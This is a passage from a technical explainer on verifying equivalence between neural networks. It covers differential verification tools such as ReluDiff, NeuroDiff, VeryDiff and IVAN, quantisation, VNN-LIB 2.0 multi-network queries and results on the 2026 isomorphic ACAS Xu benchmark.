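If the result is never positive, j is always among g's top k classes. Picking out the highest scores requires extra binary variables. Mixed-integer programs don't allow strict inequalities, so Kleine Büning and colleagues break ties by requiring f's top score to exceed the others by at least a small margin. The check therefore doesn't cover inputs where f's lead is smaller.

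Their test network recognises handwritten digits in images of 8 × 8 pixels with values from 0 to 16, and has hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLUs. They compared it with pruned versions that had lost 10% to 90% of their weights, and with smaller "student" networks trained on its outputs. They ran the commercial solver Gurobi on a two-core laptop.

Without limits on the input, the solver found counterexamples for all the networks within a minute. The one shown in the paper doesn't look like a digit, and the paper treats such counterexamples as negligible in practice. Training only encourages networks to agree near the training data, so the paper restricts the queries to regions around it. It groups the training images into clusters whose images share a label, takes the five densest (each with 66 to 91 images) and allows only inputs within some distance of a cluster's centre. This distance is the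 sum of the changes to all pixels.

Kleine Büning and colleagues then looked for the largest radius within which the networks still agree, by minimising the radius at which a counterexample exists. Maximising the radius directly wouldn't work, because the solver could choose the centre as the input, where the networks agree, and make the radius arbitrarily large. A disagreement has to exceed a small threshold to count as a counterexample, so a smaller disagreement might lie closer to the centre. A separate query with a fixed radius therefore has to confirm that the networks agree inside it.

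Pruning up to half of the weights left the radii roughly unchanged. At 60% and 70%, the radii shrank for two clusters but stayed level or grew for the other three. At 80% and 90%, they shrank. The student networks' radii also depended on how their neurons were arranged. For some clusters, the student with three layers of 12 ReLUs agreed with the original on much smaller regions than students with 36 ReLUs in one or two layers did. It also had the lowest accuracy of the students.

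The argmax queries took between one and 30 minutes. Queries for k = 2 were harder, and many reached the three-hour limit with only upper and lower bounds on the radius. As with robustness queries, the solver was faster on small radii than on large ones, but at very large radii it sometimes found a counterexample quickly.

A counterexample from a restricted region can be informative, but it doesn't show which network is wrong. Within a radius of 13.6, less than the full range of a single pixel, the solver found an image that looks like a zero. The original network classified it as 0, and the version with 20% of its weights pruned classified it as 6. At twice that radius, the solver found an image that the original classified as 5 and a version with half its weights pruned classified as 0. Kleine Büning and colleagues judged that the original was wrong about this image, and they suggest retraining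 it on such images.

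## How do equivalence checkers use the similarity of two networks?

If two networks have the same structure and similar weights, a checker can pair each neuron with its counterpart and bound the difference between their values. Researchers call this differential verification. These bounds are often much tighter than those from analysing each network alone and subtracting the results, so the checker needs fewer splits.

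The small network from the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2) with x between −1 and 1, shows the effect if each of its ReLUs counts as a network of its own:

f(x) = ReLU(x), g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.2).

Their difference is y, which is never negative, so the property y < 0.3 now means that f and g are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.3.

Analysed separately, f lies between 0 and 1 and g between 0 and 0.8, so their difference could be anything from −0.8 to 1. Triangle relaxations narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.6, which is still too wide, so the solver has to split. But the inputs to the two ReLUs, x and x − 0.2, always differ by 0.2. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the outputs differ by at most 0.2, which proves equivalence without a split.

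An earlier section used the inequality a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.2 to get past the convex relaxation barrier. Differential verification produces an inequality of this kind for every pair of neurons.

### Passing a difference through the layers

Let z and a be a neuron's values before and after the ReLU in the first network, and z′ and a′ those of its counterpart in the second. In a linear layer with weights w and w′ and constants b and b′, each incoming neuron contributes two terms to the difference, and the constants add a third:

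z − z′ = w(a − a′) + (w − w′)a′ + (b − b′).

The first term passes on the difference from the previous layer. The other two add new differences because the networks have different weights and constants. All three are zero when the networks are identical and receive the same input.

For example, suppose the first network computes 2a₁ − a₂, the second computes 2a₁′ − 0.9a₂′, and all four values lie between 0 and 1. If a₁ − a₁′ is between 0 and 0.1 and a₂ − a₂′ is between −0.05 and 0.05, then by the rule, the difference between the sums is between −0.15 and 0.25. Bounding each sum separately and then subtracting would give a range of −3 to 2.9.

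The term (w − w′)a′ contains the value of a neuron, not just a difference, so the checker still has to bound the neurons of at least one network in the usual way.

For a ReLU, let d = z − z′. The result depends on which side of zero each input lies:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | a − a′ |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | exactly d |
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
| active | inactive | z, which lies between 0 and d |
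| inactive | active | −z′, which lies between d and 0 |

In the third row, z′ is at most 0, so z can't exceed z − z′. The fourth row follows in the same way.

If both ReLUs are unstable, the checker has to allow for every row, so a − a′ can lie anywhere between 0 and d. This loses some precision. In the example, d is exactly 0.2, but after the ReLU the checker can only place the difference between 0 and 0.2. If both ReLUs are known to be active, no precision is lost.

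These rules also automate the hand calculation from the previous section for the MNIST network with one or two changed weights.

### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced the method in 2020 with the tool ReluDiff. ReluDiff first computes an interval for every difference, layer by layer. If the final interval is too wide, it uses the gradients of both networks to choose which input range to halve, then repeats the analysis on each half. They tested it on networks whose weights they rounded from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and reported that it was orders of magnitude faster than solvers designed for a single network.

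Rounding suits the method because each weight changes very little. Converting a weight between -1 and 1 to the 16-bit format changes it by at most about 0.00024. In a first layer that takes 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, these changes together move a neuron's sum by at most about 0.19. If all the weights are between -0.06 and 0.06, the limit is about 0.012.

But intervals don't record how one difference depends on another. Suppose two neurons have differences that are always equal, each between 0 and 0.2, and the next layer subtracts one neuron from the other. The true difference is then 0, but intervals give −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can add up over many layers.

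NeuroDiff, which Paulsen and colleagues published later in 2020, reduces the problem by using linear formulas instead of plain intervals. If d lies between −0.1 and 0.3, for instance, the table above implies

0.25(d − 0.3) ≤ a − a′ ≤ 0.75(d + 0.1).

At d = 0, these lines limit the difference to between −0.075 and 0.075, whereas the interval would allow −0.1 to 0.3. NeuroDiff also introduces new variables for neurons whose difference bounds have built up large errors. Paulsen and colleagues reported that, at best, it was 1,000 times faster and five times more accurate than ReluDiff.

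### When the structures do not match

Differential verification only helps if paired neurons do nearly the same job. The mirror image of the small network from the previous section,

y′ = 0.2 − ReLU(0.2 − x) + ReLU(−x),

computes the same function as y, so the true difference is 0. But if a checker pairs the ReLUs in the order in which they appear, the difference rules with intervals give a range from −4.2 to 4.2. Analysing the two networks separately gives −2 to 2. The difference rules do worse than no pairing at all because the outgoing weights have opposite signs, which makes the term (w − w′)a′ large.

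The rescaled copy from the previous section, with doubled incoming weights and a halved outgoing weight, causes the same problem. Suppose the original neuron's sum lies between −1 and 1 and its outgoing weight is 1. The true difference is 0, but the difference rules with intervals give a range of −1 to 2, which is wider than the −1 to 1 from separate analysis. A checker could undo the rescaling by first bringing all neurons to a common scale, and could undo a reordering by sorting the neurons.

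Pruning individual weights and retraining both keep the network's structure, but with retraining, the differences between the two networks grow as their weights diverge. A distilled student network with fewer layers has no natural counterpart for many of the original's neurons.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, the 2021 work by Teuber and colleagues, therefore takes a different route that needs no pairing. It extends an algorithm for single networks:

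1. Send the set of allowed inputs through the first network, and cut it in two whenever a ReLU can be both active and inactive.
2. Send each resulting piece through the second network and cut it in the same way.
3. On each final piece, both networks are linear, so a linear program can find the largest difference between their outputs.

For the small network and its mirror image, all the cuts fall at x = 0 or x = 0.2. This leaves three pieces, and the difference is exactly 0 on each.

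The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, though similarity helps a little. If the networks are identical, the second one adds no cuts, because every ReLU in it already has a fixed sign on each piece. If the weights differ slightly, the cuts shift and create thin extra pieces, such as the one from 0 to 0.2 for f and g.

### Difference bounds on zonotopes

In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber and colleagues present VeryDiff, a tool that replaces the intervals with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables e₁, e₂, …, each between −1 and 1. If two neurons depend on the same variable, subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part.

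Even without difference bounds, zonotopes keep the two networks linked through linear layers. With x = e₁, the ReLU inputs of f and g are e₁ and e₁ − 0.2, and subtracting them gives exactly 0.2. The trouble starts at the ReLUs, because each unstable one needs a new variable for its approximation error:

f: a = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂

g: a′ = 0.16 + 0.4e₁ + 0.24e₃

The errors e₂ and e₃ are independent, so they can't cancel. The difference is 0.09 + 0.1e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.24e₃, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.68. Even two identical copies of f would seem to differ by up to 0.5.

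VeryDiff therefore computes a zonotope for the difference between the networks, in addition to one for each network. For f and g, the ReLU rule turns the difference of 0.2 into 0.1 + 0.1e₄, which ranges from 0 to 0.2. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a similar example with two identical copies of a two-input network. Separate zonotopes allow a nonzero difference between the copies, while the difference zonotope is exactly 0 at every layer.

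The 2026 work applies the technique to global robustness, the property that similar inputs get similar outputs everywhere, not just around one chosen image. The two networks being compared are identical but their inputs differ, so the analysis starts with a difference equal to the allowed change in the input instead of 0.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* compares VeryDiff with and without difference bounds. On the MNIST queries, the bounds helped prove ε-equivalence for larger input regions. This is consistent with the example, where both ReLUs are stable if x lies between 0.5 and 1. No new variables appear in that case, and ordinary zonotopes already give a difference of exactly 0.2. Larger regions contain more unstable ReLUs, so more independent errors accumulate.

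VeryDiff's lead over other tools also depended on the benchmark. It solved 2% more queries in one comparison and 328% more in another. Its developers report a median speed-up of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN on pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. That speed-up is so large because these networks suit the method, and it doesn't carry over to equivalence checking in general.

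### Why argmax equivalence gains less

In the same experiments, difference bounds slowed the verification of argmax equivalence. Near a tie, even a small difference in scores can change the top class.

Suppose f and g are the class 1 scores of two classifiers, and class 2 always scores 0.5. The first classifier chooses class 1 when x ≥ 0.5, and the second when x ≥ 0.7. They disagree when 0.5 ≤ x < 0.7, although their scores never differ by more than 0.2. Shrinking the shift from 0.2 to 0.001 narrows this range but doesn't eliminate it.

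A bound on the difference therefore proves argmax equivalence only if the winning class is far enough ahead. If the first network's top class leads every other class by m, and no score differs between the networks by more than ε, then that class leads by at least m − 2ε in the second network, which proves equivalence if ε is less than m/2. In a region that contains a tie, m is 0, so no positive ε is small enough. The checker still has to compute the third zonotope for every subproblem, which adds work for little benefit.

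VeryDiff's developers therefore propose a weaker property, which requires the networks to agree only where the first one is confident. Confidence here means the probability the network assigns to its top class. Under softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. If the top class has probability p above ½, every other class has at most 1 − p, so the top class's score must exceed every other score by at least ln(p/(1 − p)).

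| Confidence required | Smallest lead | Score differences that prove agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none |
| 90% | 2.20 | below 1.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | below 2.30 |

Difference bounds can now help, because the requirement excludes inputs close to a tie. In the experiments, they helped on two families of benchmarks. However, the guarantee does not cover inputs on which the first network has low confidence, and a compressed network may be most likely to go wrong on those inputs.

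### Quantised networks

Quantisation often rounds the values that neurons pass on as well as the weights. The rule for linear layers covers rounded weights, as in the ReluDiff tests, but rounded neuron values need an extra step. If the permitted values are s apart, each rounding can change a value by up to s/2, so the checker widens its bounds on the difference by s/2 after every layer. It also has to account for values outside the permitted range, which the quantised network clips.

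A small rounding error can grow quickly with depth. Suppose the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 3, and each rounding adds an error of at most 0.002, which is about the maximum for 8-bit numbers between 0 and 1. If we ignore changes to the weights, the bound on the difference between the two networks is 0.002 after the first layer, 0.008 after the second, 0.026 after the third, 0.08 after the fourth and 0.728 after the sixth. The true difference may be much smaller, since the rounding errors rarely all shift the result in the same direction.

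QEBVerif, a tool that Zhang, Song and Sun presented in 2023, handles networks with both rounded weights and rounded neuron values. It first uses differential analysis to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs. If the bound is too loose, it encodes both networks exactly as a mixed-integer program, where integer variables represent the rounding. This second stage makes the method complete but can take exponential time, as with other mixed-integer solvers.

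### Reusing an earlier proof

Sometimes the user only needs to know that an updated network still has a property proved for the old one, not that the two are equivalent. A bound on the difference between their outputs can be enough to show this without verifying the new network from scratch. For example, the small network's output is at most 0.2 and the limit is 0.3, so any new version whose output differs from it by less than 0.1 also has the property.

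This requires enough margin in the old proof. If the margin is too small, the checker can reuse the old proof's search tree instead. IVAN, which Ugare and colleagues published in 2023, starts with the splits that worked for the old network and computes new bounds for each leaf. If the new bounds don't prove the property on a leaf, IVAN splits that leaf further.

For the small network, the old tree has one split, on the first ReLU. If an update changes the 0.2 to 0.21, the output is at most 0.21 on the active leaf and at most 0 on the inactive leaf. Both bounds are still below 0.3, so two bound computations prove the property, compared with three when starting from the root.

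Skipping the inner nodes can save only about half the work, because a tree with 1,000 leaves has 999 inner nodes. IVAN saves more by removing splits that barely tightened the bounds and using the old run to choose better ones. Ugare and colleagues reported average speed-ups of 2.4 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu.

Reusing the old splits can't lead to a false UNSAT, because an active branch and an inactive branch cover every input whatever the weights are, and IVAN recomputes the bounds for the new network. Conflict clauses are less safe to reuse. For example, a clause might rule out two ReLUs both being active, but a change in the weights can make it possible.

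In an earlier method called proof transfer (2022), Ugare, Singh and Misailovic look for a region of hidden values in the middle of the network from which the remaining layers always produce the right class. After the network is updated, they check once that this still holds. They can then reuse the region for each set of inputs, and only need to show that the first few layers map those inputs into it.

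This saves time if many queries share the same set, for instance when a sticker could cover any of 100 places on one image. If the network has six layers and the queries share a set after the second, the checker would process two layers for each query and the last four only once, for a total of 204 layers instead of 600. In practice, not every query fits into the set, and the reported speed-up was at most 4.1 times.

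### Queries that name several networks

A solver can use the similarity of two networks only if it knows which networks belong together. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the user state this in the query. After a line with the version number, the equivalence query for f and g looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
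  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (== U[0] X[0]))
(assert (or (>= (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.3)
            (<= (- Y[0] V[0]) -0.3)))
```

Each network has its own input variable, so the user has to add the condition that both inputs are equal. Without it, the solver could set x = 1 for f and x = −1 for g and report a meaningless counterexample. The user assigns model files to the names f and g only when starting the solver, so the same query also works for later versions of the networks.

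The line `isomorphic-to` declares that two networks have the same graph of operations, though their weights may differ. For two copies of the same file, the user writes `equal-to` instead. Roy and colleagues give retraining and quantisation as uses for `isomorphic-to`, and monotonicity and global robustness as uses for `equal-to`. A declaration can't refer to a network that itself refers to another, so in a query with three copies, the second and third must both refer to the first.

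Roy and colleagues expect these declarations to make solvers much more efficient, because a solver can transfer bounds from one network to the other. If the networks are isomorphic, the solver has to adjust the bounds for the change in weights, as the difference rules do. For example, the output of g is at most 0.8, but f reaches 1, so g's bound doesn't hold for f. The declaration doesn't specify how close the weights are, so two isomorphic networks may share only their layout.

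A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can include both a 32-bit network and its 8-bit quantised version, because isomorphic networks may use different number types. But the query can't subtract an 8-bit output from a 32-bit one, because VNN-LIB 2.0 currently forbids comparing numbers of different types. Declaring everything as "real" avoids this restriction, but it also allows the solver to ignore rounding, which a quantisation check should cover.

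### The isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark

The 2026 competition included a benchmark called isomorphic_acasxu_2026, which is available only in VNN-LIB 2.0. It has 50 queries, 50 networks and an average limit of about 100 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description from its designers when they published their report. The name suggests pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, but they don't explain how the pairs were made, how close their weights are or which kind of equivalence is being checked.

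Four of the 13 solvers gave answers:

| Solver | UNSAT | SAT | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 12 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 18 |

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and CORA each found all four counterexamples and differed only in their proofs. PyRAT had the second-highest number of proofs but found no counterexamples.

Some of these solvers did much better on the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark, which has one network per query and a similar time limit. Vibecheck proved all 139 of the properties that hold in that benchmark, and CORA proved 137. On the isomorphic benchmark, they proved 74% and 61% of the 46 properties. The two benchmarks test different properties, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much harder a second network makes the proofs.

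PyRAT's developers say that "relational zonotopic domains" let their solver handle relations between inputs and networks. This may be why PyRAT proved more of these queries than Vibecheck, although Vibecheck proved more on the main set of benchmarks. But the results don't show that such techniques are necessary, since α,β-CROWN proved all 46 queries and its developers mention no special method for comparing networks when they describe it.

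A companion benchmark, monotonic_acasxu_2026, has the same number of queries and the same total time limit. It also lacks a description. Monotonicity normally means comparing a network's outputs on two ordered inputs, so each query probably contains two copies of one network. All 50 queries were SAT. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV found counterexamples for all of them, and CORA found counterexamples for 47. NNV has no recorded answers on the isomorphic benchmark, where 46 of the 50 queries needed a proof.
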